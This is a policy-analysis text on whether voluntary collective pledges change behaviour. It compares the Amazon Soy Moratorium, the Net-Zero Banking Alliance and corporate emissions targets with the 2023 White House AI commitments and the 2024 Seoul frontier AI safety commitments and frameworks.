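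In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2026), Rausch, Reis and colleagues projected that the moratorium's end could lead to as much as 1.4 million hectares (14,000 square kilometres) of additional deforestation over ten years. That is close to the 18,000 square kilometres that Heilmayr and colleagues think the moratorium saved in its first decade. The two estimates aren't independent, since Rausch and Gibbs worked on both. The 2026 paper was also co-written by an employee of Greenpeace, which campaigned for the moratorium. There is no sign of the increase yet. When the court ruled in August, Associated Press reported that Brazilian deforestation was at its lowest level in a decade.

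## Net-zero pledges by banks and other companies

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was the banking industry's main joint climate pledge. It began in April 2021 with 43 members and closed in October 2025, lasting about four and a half years, compared with almost 20 for the soy traders' moratorium. Many other companies have set emissions targets on their own. Hundreds of those targets expired in 2020, and researchers have checked what happened to them.

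### A strict pledge without a clear penalty

Most of the emissions a bank can influence come from the companies it lends to. Members of the alliance promised to bring these "financed emissions" to net zero by 2050, so that removals of greenhouse gases would balance any emissions that remained. Each bank had 18 months to set its first targets for 2030, and three years to set targets for all or most of nine sectors, including coal, cement and power generation. It also had to report its progress and, within four years, get an outside body to validate its targets. For banks that joined in 2021, the validation deadline fell in 2025, the year the alliance closed.

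This was a parallel collective pledge with some joint monitoring by a UN secretariat. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, call it one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks but found it unclear whether a bank would face any sanction for missing its targets. The secretariat suggested only that it could remove banks that didn't report.

Large members could also threaten to leave if the rules became stricter. In 2022, a UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges wanted members to phase out coal, oil and gas. According to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*, several US banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, reportedly threatened to leave over stricter enforcement, and the alliance then said it would impose no additional requirements. A few months later, Triodos, a Dutch member that favoured stricter rules, complained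 that the campaign's requirements no longer applied. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reports that members voted in April 2025 to loosen the framework further and accept a wider range of paths to net zero.

### Whether members lent differently

Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's records of nearly all euro-area bank loans to euro-area companies. Of the 331 banking groups in the data, 34 had joined the alliance. Members had average assets of €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the others. Mining, which here includes coal, oil and gas, made up 1.39% of members' worldwide lending and 0.47% of the others'. As with Responsible Care, the companies that signed were larger and more involved in pollution than those that didn't.

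The researchers therefore compared changes in lending. Suppose a member bank promises to reduce the emissions it finances in the cement industry, and its lending then falls by 10% to cement makers and by 4% to sectors it hasn't targeted. The gap is six percentage points. If the gap is also six points at banks outside the alliance, the estimated effect of joining is zero. Sastry and colleagues' preferred version compares loans from members and non-members to the same company in the same year. This helps distinguish a bank's refusal to lend from a fall in the company's demand for credit.

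| | Estimated effect of a bank's joining | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to the sectors it targeted, euro area | +1% | −3% to +5% |
| Lending to mining, euro area | −1% | −13% to +12% |
| Lending to mining, worldwide | +17% | −4% to +43% |
| Emissions of companies that mainly borrow from it | −1% | −7% to +5% |

Member banks did not charge polluting companies noticeably higher interest or finance significantly more renewable power, and their borrowers were no more likely to set emissions targets of their own. Members became about three percentage points more likely than non-members to take on new borrowers in the sectors they had targeted. None of these estimates differs significantly from zero.

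The result for targeted sectors is precise enough to rule out a large cut in lending. The emissions result, which covers 844 companies, is weaker. It is compatible with a 7% reduction, which would be large for such a short period. Most of the banks joined in 2021 and the data end in 2023, so the data can't distinguish a bank that planned to act closer to its 2030 deadline from one that planned nothing. Sastry and colleagues reported in an earlier version that members reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted, but by no more than other banks did. On that reading, members did some of what they had pledged, but the pledge had no effect.

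Members' overall rating from MSCI, which grades companies on environmental and social conduct, rose by about 0.6 of a notch after they joined (a full notch is the step from AA to AAA). This comparison doesn't include other banks, whose ratings may have risen too.

The evidence from poorer countries looks more favorable to pledges. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries and found stronger green practices at banks that had signed international climate initiatives. But banks that already had such practices may have been more willing to sign.

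### Banks that pledged alone

Some banks made climate pledges individually before the alliance existed. Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, studied banks that pledged between 2015 and 2018 to set targets through the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' targets fit climate science. They followed 2,216 companies and compared those that had already been borrowing from these banks with those that hadn't.

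These pledges changed lending. Among companies whose banks had pledged, emissions one standard deviation higher were associated with a 5.5% reduction in total debt, relative to similar companies whose banks had not pledged. The banks mostly stopped taking part in loans to high emitters instead of lending them smaller amounts. The affected companies invested less and shrank slightly, but their emissions did not fall. Their environmental ratings improved, mainly because of what they communicated. The banks don't seem to have been persuaded, since they cut credit most sharply to polluters that had announced their own emissions pledges.

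The individual pledges apparently changed lending more than the joint one did. Kacperczyk and Peydró attribute this to timing and credibility, because a bank that pledged before it was fashionable probably meant it. This selection effect would also explain why the later, much larger alliance achieved less, even if acting jointly did no harm. The two studies also define polluters differently, and only one is limited to large loans shared among several banks.

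The content of a bank's pledge may matter more than whether the bank makes it jointly with others. Green and Vallee's *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* examines policies under which banks stop financing coal. It finds that coal plants were more likely to close if their owners depended on banks with such policies, and it estimates that emissions fell by 0.62 gigatonnes as a result. Anyone can check whether a bank has lent to a coal company, whereas "aligning a portfolio with net zero" leaves the bank a lot of discretion. But specific policies don't always work. Sastry and colleagues cite a study that found no retreat by banks from companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops.

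### The departures of 2024 and 2025

Goldman Sachs announced on 6 December 2024 that it was leaving the alliance. Wells Fargo, Citi and Bank of America followed before the end of the year, Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan on 7 January, according to Banking Dive. These were the six largest US banks, and they all left in about a month. Canadian banks left next, then banks elsewhere. In August 2025, the alliance suspended its activities and asked its members whether to replace membership with published guidance. On 3 October, the members voted to close it immediately. It had about 140 members at its peak and still had 120 at the end.

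Republican politicians had warned that membership might break antitrust law, and Donald Trump had just won the presidential election. The banks said little about the warnings or the election. Goldman told reporters that it remained committed to its climate targets and had "the capabilities to achieve our goals". Citi said it had made progress towards its own net-zero goals and would concentrate on a partner organisation, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero. Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025) reports that JPMorgan gave no reason but said it was focused on "pragmatic solutions". Earlier in 2024, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had told shareholders that the bank would "use the word 'commitment' much more reservedly in the future".

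If these statements are accurate, Goldman and Citi replaced a collective pledge with individual ones without breaking any commitment. The lending study also suggests that leaving might change little, since joining had changed little. But that study covered European banks, and the first banks to leave were American. A bank's targets are also harder to track once no common body collects its reports, and companies have often let such targets disappear.

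### What happened to the targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. It uses reports the companies submitted to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data. It includes only targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

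| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

The airline Finnair is an example of the last group. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements for 2020 did not include its 2020 target but did include new targets for 2025 and 2045.

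Some companies dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues used later emissions figures to calculate the outcome for some of the dropped targets, and found that 63% of those would have been missed. If that share held for all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 290 of the 1,041 companies would have fallen short, or 28%, compared with the 8% that openly did. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the dropped targets, since only 15% were dropped in 2020.

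Although 61% of the companies met their targets, the study didn't estimate how much they would have cut emissions without them. These companies were already better environmental performers than others that reported to CDP. Companies that met their targets also did not cut emissions significantly more than companies that dropped theirs, so some of the successful targets may have been easy. The companies reported their own outcomes.

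### Why reputation did so little

Jiang and colleagues found almost no penalties for companies that missed their targets. Share prices, the tone of press coverage, environmental ratings and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders did not change significantly after a miss. Companies that missed unambitious targets did receive lower environmental scores from MSCI. The sample included only 88 missed targets, so the study could have missed small reactions in the other measures. Announcing a target had improved both press coverage and environmental ratings, so a company could benefit from setting a target and face little penalty for missing it.

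The risk of bad press gives companies only a weak incentive to meet their targets. The press reported three of the 88 misses, or about 3.4%. If a company suffers a reputational penalty only when the press reports its miss, the penalty would have to be about 29 times the cost of meeting the target before fear of exposure alone made it worthwhile to meet it.

Companies that admitted missing their targets were also more likely to receive press coverage. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed their targets, and 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. All three companies that received press coverage (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan) were among the 26. Around the time of the articles, the shares of FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by about 4% and 6%, relative to what the market would predict, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals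 the following year. Two cases are weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but they suggest that investors may react when somebody points out a failure.

But publishing more data may not be enough. Investors who subscribed to CDP could see the 2020 results from October 2021, and there was still no detectable reaction. Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure were also more likely to let their targets disappear, perhaps because openly missing one would have been more embarrassing there. Requiring companies to report the final outcome of every target they announce would stop them from doing this. The earlier finding that companies completed more of their share buybacks once they had to publish quarterly figures gives some reason to think such a rule would help.

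### Did joint membership make it easier to leave?

Membership made it harder for banks to leave quietly. A company can let its own target lapse unnoticed, but newspapers around the world reported when Goldman left the alliance. Banks could, however, excuse leaving by saying that they would keep their own targets. Membership also exposed them to an antitrust accusation that a bank acting alone would mostly avoid. Some American critics assumed that members were refusing to finance fossil fuels, so banks risked punishment for a boycott that the European data suggest wasn't happening.

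The exits may have been a cascade, in which each departure makes the next more likely, or each bank may have responded separately to the same political pressure. In a hypothetical group of six banks, the first will leave under political pressure alone, the second once one other bank has left, the third once two have left, and so on. All six leave, although only the first would have left on its own. If the second bank had waited for two departures, the exits would have stopped after the first. To an outside observer, the cascade would look the same as six banks responding separately to the same pressure at slightly different speeds.

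The evidence that common pressure drove the exits is fairly strong. All six US banks left between Trump's election and his inauguration. Mortgage Professional America's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance* describes a 31 December letter in which the head of the secretariat acknowledged the difficult political environment and predicted more American departures. Most members outside the US stayed until the final vote. But common pressure doesn't easily explain why the other exits followed Goldman's so quickly. Each departure probably left the remaining US members more exposed to political attack.

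Minutes from the banks' board meetings would help to settle this. If JPMorgan decided before 6 December to leave, it wasn't following Goldman. Researchers could also test whether the banks with the most business in hostile states left first, which would suggest political pressure. If banks instead left soon after their closest competitors, even when they had little business in those states, that would suggest a cascade. It would be especially informative if a bank left for an unrelated reason, such as a merger, and its rivals then followed. Six large US banks are too few for a statistical test, but later departures by banks in other countries might provide enough cases.

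If banks left the alliance because others had left, their reasons would also have differed from the soy traders'. A trader that stayed in the moratorium risked losing business to those that had left. A bank that stayed in the alliance ran less of that risk if, like the European members, it had not been turning polluters away. An American bank had more reason to fear being the last one left in the alliance when Congress held its next hearing.

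A joint pledge also has a weakness that individual pledges don't, because a vote can end it for every member, including any that want to keep it. The alliance's 120 remaining banks ended theirs with a single vote. Each can still use the alliance's guidance to set targets, but now has to decide alone whether to do so.

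## The White House commitments of 2023

Unlike the banks' climate alliance, the first big joint pledge by AI developers had no secretariat, no deadlines and no members who could vote to close it. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which lists these signers, described the promises as "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signer on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

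### Eight promises and no auditor

In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws. They would involve independent experts and pay particular attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias, and models that can copy themselves. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Finally, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model.

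The other four promises were meant to earn the public's trust. The companies would mark AI-generated images and audio so that people could recognise them, and publish a report on each important new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. They would also prioritise research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

This was a parallel pledge, so the companies had no obligations to one another. The text named no auditor or penalty. Apart from the reports on new models, it didn't require companies to show the public what they had done.

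A parallel pledge does little for a company that loses business by being careful. In testimony to the US Senate, Harris (2024) gave the example of Facebook, which decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos. TikTok supplied them instead, and Facebook later introduced very similar videos to win back its market share. A joint pledge could have prevented this only if TikTok had signed and kept it.

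The July text covered only models beyond the "current industry frontier", which was also ambiguous. If "current" meant July 2023, when the frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, most leading models would soon have been covered. If it meant the day of each release, only a model more powerful than all existing ones would be covered. For the September signers, the White House changed the wording to models more powerful than the company's own best, so companies behind the frontier would also have models to test.

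### What the companies had documented by the end of 2024

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. They searched each company's own public documents up to 31 December 2024. A company earned a mark for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

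Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring by coin flip would agree about 50% of the time, so the initial agreement was decent but not high. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording.

The average score was 53.3%, although the abstracts of different versions give 52%, 53% or 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 marks) and Apple lowest with 13.3% (four marks). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the other companies had signed more than 15 months before it.

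| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Reports on new models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The 92% for marking images and audio is misleading because half of the companies had no models that make images or audio, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any promise, although Apple, which makes image models, scored zero. Six of those eight help run an industry body that develops a common standard for labelling such content.

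The study gives two figures for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body, because it scores Palantir in two ways. The researchers didn't consider Palantir a frontier developer, so the detailed scores give it all three marks by default, while the abstract counts it among 11 companies with none. Half of Palantir's 14 marks in the detailed scores came by default. A pledge to guard frontier models makes little sense for a company that has none, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges give companies duties that match their business. The White House partly did this in a 2024 pledge on AI-generated sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.

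Companies did best on the promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway, but only five published the safety evaluations needed for credit in the study. Every indicator also counts equally, so the seven on reports outweigh the three on red-teaming. IBM scored 53% with no points for red-teaming, protecting model weights or rewarding people who report flaws.

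A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but got no credit for them because its documents didn't show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the score for model weight security may be too low. But at least one company had documented each of the three measures, so the others could probably disclose more.

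Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for steps in the right direction, even when other conduct contradicted them, because the commitments didn't specify how much was enough. This made some marks generous. Meta, for example, earned one for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

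### What journalists found after a year

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers how they had kept each promise, and all except Inflection answered. According to *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, the Benton Institute's summary of its resulting article, companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear whether they would have done so without the commitments.

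Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers, said most companies technically met most of the promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders who reported certain flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought these narrow programmes arguably still complied because the promise was so vague.

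The two assessments disagree about OpenAI. Transformer reported that OpenAI's rewards programme excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks because it had extended the programme to "model issues". The disagreement may be about which model problems have to be included. OpenAI didn't necessarily change the programme between the two assessments, since the document Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023.

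Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The later study gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but it scored a different model, o1, and deliberately excluded press reports and leaks, so no such allegation could have lowered the score. A company that tests hastily can earn the same marks as one that tests carefully if they describe their tests in similar terms.

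Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledge names this risk. When Transformer asked about it, Meta replied that it tested for the ability to hack autonomously, which might be a first step towards self-copying. It defended the tests it already ran and, as far as the article reports, didn't offer to add the missing one. Hallsworth would expect people to react this way to public exposure, but one reply is very little evidence. Meta might also have argued that its models weren't powerful enough to fall under the pledge.

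Companies had no obligation to answer such questions. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, published emails from its attempt to find out what companies had done. For a progress report, it asked Amazon in December 2024 for a statement about the company's pledges. A spokeswoman later wrote that several colleagues were unexpectedly absent and she was still waiting for information. The delay doesn't mean that Amazon had broken a pledge.

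### The Frontier Model Forum

Each company's promise to share information included setting up or joining a forum for developing safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, the month they signed. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members use the forum to share information, and it publishes technical reports, partly to help companies keep their voluntary pledges.

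Wang and her co-authors found that Forum members scored much higher than non-members, and that companies that signed early scored higher than later signers.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |

The six members also had the six highest scores. The chance that six companies picked at random from the 16 would be the top six is 1 in 8,008, so this result is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

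All six Forum members signed in July 2023, so Forum membership and early signing can't count as separate pieces of evidence. Inflection, the only other company to sign that month, scored 36.7%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than whatever the Forum's members have in common, though one company isn't enough to settle the question.

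The scoring creates a small part of the gap. The researchers gave members two marks simply for belonging to the Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for taking part in a forum that shares information on risks. If we leave out both indicators, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

Selection probably explains much of the rest. In May 2023, two months before anybody signed the pledge, the White House invited the chief executives of four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation": Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four later founded the Forum and took the top four places in the study. Size alone doesn't explain their lead, since Apple, Nvidia and IBM are also very large. It seems more important that the leaders were building the most capable models, which gave them more dangerous capabilities to test for and more public questions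 to answer.

Membership may still have improved conduct. The Forum's technical reports could help a company design better tests, and a company whose closest rivals publish their red-teaming might not want to be the only one that doesn't. The four founders averaged 78.3%, compared with 66.7% for Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only seven months. We would expect this difference if membership gradually made companies more careful, but also if the most careful companies founded the Forum.

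Researchers could test this by scoring Amazon's and Meta's documents from April 2024, just before they joined the Forum, and comparing the results with the December scores. If the Forum helped, both companies should have improved more than similar companies that stayed out. With only two companies, a small difference would mean little, but a ten-mark rise at both would be hard to dismiss.

All 16 companies had signed the same joint pledge, so comparing members of the Forum, an industry association, with non-members can't show whether companies keep joint pledges better than individual ones. If membership did have a real effect, that would suggest that a joint pledge works better when the signers have somewhere to compare their methods.

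### What the companies would have done anyway

The 53.3% measures only the follow-through that companies had documented. If OpenAI would have earned 23 of its 25 marks without signing, for example, the pledge raised its score by only two marks, or about seven percentage points.

Companies earned some of their marks for conduct that predates the pledge. Salesforce received its mark for protecting children because of its role in a technology task force, and the researchers' source for that role dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. Under the pledge's wording, companies could also keep the promise to reward people who report flaws by adding AI systems to programmes they already had. The founders of the Forum had probably begun planning it before they signed, since four rivals can't easily set up an association within days. But their talks with the White House may have prompted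 the plan, in which case the pledge influenced them before they signed it.

Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies before they signed, or any company that never signed. They have published their search scripts and the reason for every score, so other researchers could do both. Those researchers could apply the 30 indicators to archived documents from June 2023, then make a difference-in-differences comparison with developers such as Mistral and xAI, which didn't sign this pledge but promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks.

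Even in this comparison, part of any increase in the scores could reflect greater disclosure, because companies may have published more after signing without changing how they tested their models. Greater disclosure would be a real effect, since the companies had promised to publish reports, but it wouldn't by itself make a model safer. To learn whether the tests had improved, researchers would need internal records or interviews with the people who ran them.

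The researchers recommend that companies report what they have done on each promise, for example six months after signing, and explain what they changed because of it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its voluntary pledges and what it has done on each. Such reports would make it easier to check whether companies kept their promises, but a company's own account of what it would have done without the pledge is weak evidence. An outside auditor, which the White House accord of September 2026 calls for, could at least check whether the reported tests took place.

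President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the pledges, according to the White House, so part of their effect may have come through government policy. Donald Trump later rescinded the order, but Wang and colleagues note that the pledges "were not undone". The pledges have no fixed end date. The companies meant to keep them until regulation covered the same issues, but the text leaves open which country's regulation would count. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act already covers enough of those issues to release it. It could also stop keeping its promises, and outsiders might not notice, because it has no membership to resign.

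## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the safety frameworks that followed

Ten months after the first companies signed the White House text, AI developers made a second joint pledge. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Outsiders can check this part of the pledge easily because they only have to see whether a framework exists.

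### What the companies promised

Nine of the 16 original signatories had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, and xAI from the US. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the total to 20.

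AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. Each company has to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below the thresholds.

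For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable to release a model that could guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. It tests a new model, finds that it can do this, and adds filters that block such requests. It then hires experts to try to get past the filters. The company has promised not to release the model if the experts succeed and it can't fix the problem.

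Like the White House text, the Seoul commitments were a parallel pledge with no auditor and no penalty. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The text does say that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Companies with less advanced models had still promised to publish a framework, and smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver did.

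### Who published a framework, and when

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, came up with the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a list of them. The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with dates from the frameworks and from papers that cite them.

| First framework | Original 16 signers | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (2023), Google DeepMind (2024) | |
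| After Seoul, in 2024 | Naver | Magic |
| February 2025, by the Paris summit | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | |
| Later | xAI (draft in February 2025, final version in August) | Nvidia (by March 2025) |
| None by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM, Samsung | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the date of Naver's framework. The date of Magic's is less certain, but METR seems to list the frameworks in order of publication and puts Magic's just before Naver's. An earlier version of METR's list already included xAI's draft but not Nvidia's framework, so Nvidia probably published after the summit.

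IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance but didn't include a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR doesn't count either document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reaches the same total, counting eight of the 20 signers, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to publish.

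Nine of the original 16 signers (56%) had a framework by the deadline, and 12 of all 20 signers (60%) had one by the end of 2025. These figures are close to the 53.3% the same industry scored on the White House promises, but the Seoul and White House percentages measure quite different things.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was stricter because it also judged what the documents contained. On 19 February 2025 it announced that ten of the 16 original signers had not fully met the pledge, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something (The Midas Project, 2025). It gave six companies an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The Fs probably went to the six original signers in the table's last row.

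If public grading works mainly by embarrassing companies, the embarrassment had little visible effect on those six, which had the worst grades. Ten months after the Midas Project graded them, METR still listed none of them as having a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and advises Mistral to publish a full one.

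### How much of this the summit caused

The summit can't have caused the first three frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the Seoul text drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), said that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and in it an OpenAI executive pointed to the one her company had adopted the year before. Google DeepMind's case is a little less clear, because it published its framework in the months before the summit, when governments were presumably already negotiating the text.

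Magic also had a framework before it signed, like the states in von Stein's study that changed their policies before they joined the treaty.

That leaves 13 original signers with no framework in May 2024. Six of them published one by the deadline, and the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Five of the six published in the first ten days of February 2025, which make up less than 4% of the time between the two summits. If the companies had published whenever they were ready, we would expect none of the six, or perhaps one, to have published in those ten days.

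But a deadline can change when a company publishes without changing whether it does. The companies had another reason to write frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that by January 2025, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act already asked signatories to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and give it to the EU's AI Office. Even without Seoul, Microsoft or Amazon might have written one for European regulators within a year or so. This argument is weaker for Naver, which published in 2024, although South Korea's government co-hosted the summit and may have taken a particular interest in whether Naver kept its commitment.

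Companies that never signed offer a rough comparison. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework, while seven of the 13 signers that started without a framework eventually produced one. This difference isn't good evidence that the pledge worked, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese and none of the three Chinese signers published a framework either. Chinese developers may have cared more about a domestic pledge, since 17 of them had made their own set of safety promises by January 2025.

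The pledge could have caused at most eight of the 12 frameworks, all but those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. I think the true number is lower but not zero. It is hard to believe that G42 and Cohere would have finished their frameworks in the same few days without the Paris summit, and it isn't obvious that either would have written one. Internal drafts would help to settle this, because a company that had circulated a draft before May 2024 was carrying out its own plan, while one whose first draft dates from December was probably writing for the summit.

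### What the frameworks contain

A company could publish a framework and still leave out what it had promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked frameworks for nine common elements, three of which correspond to the core of the Seoul text. In the March 2025 edition, nine of the 12 frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight had conditions for halting a model's release, and seven had conditions for halting its development.

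Only six companies had frameworks with all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By the December edition, xAI had added a condition for halting releases and Nvidia had added one for halting development, but the same six were still the only ones with all three. So fewer than a third of the 20 signers had a framework that covered the central promise on paper. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so the wording might be weak even in these six frameworks.

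Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, examined the wording in much more detail. Their study, first released in December 2025, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria from a proposal that adapts practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

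Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully and firmly it covered the point. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

| Company | Overall score | Framework before Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
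| G42 | 24% | No |
| Meta | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | No |
| Amazon | 18% | No |
| xAI | 16% | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No |
| Magic | 11% | No |
| Naver | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No |

The median score was 18%. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul averaged 29%, while the eight whose frameworks the pledge could have prompted averaged about 16%. The summit may have produced more frameworks, but the later ones were thinner. Banks seem to have followed the same pattern, with those that made climate pledges early changing their lending more than those that joined the alliance later. However, the early AI companies had more time to revise their frameworks, and one of them, Google DeepMind, scored below G42 and Meta.

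The low scores are partly due to the standard. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, because nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices and frontier AI only a few years. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. Suppose company A scores 80% on testing and 0% on audits, while company B scores 20% on testing and 60% on audits. Both average 40%, but a company that combined A's testing with B's audits would score 70%. For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median score.

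The ceiling is a better argument against the companies than the median is, because a developer can't easily say that nobody knows how to follow a rule a competitor has already adopted, as it can about some of what aviation does. The gap is widest for the criteria on who is responsible, where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%. G42 has a formal committee for AI risk and OpenAI has a group that advises its leaders on safety, but most of the others describe nothing similar. The overall ceiling of 54% only measures promises on paper, and a company might struggle to keep all the best ones at once.

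### Promises that nobody can check

Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" that a company can interpret as it likes.

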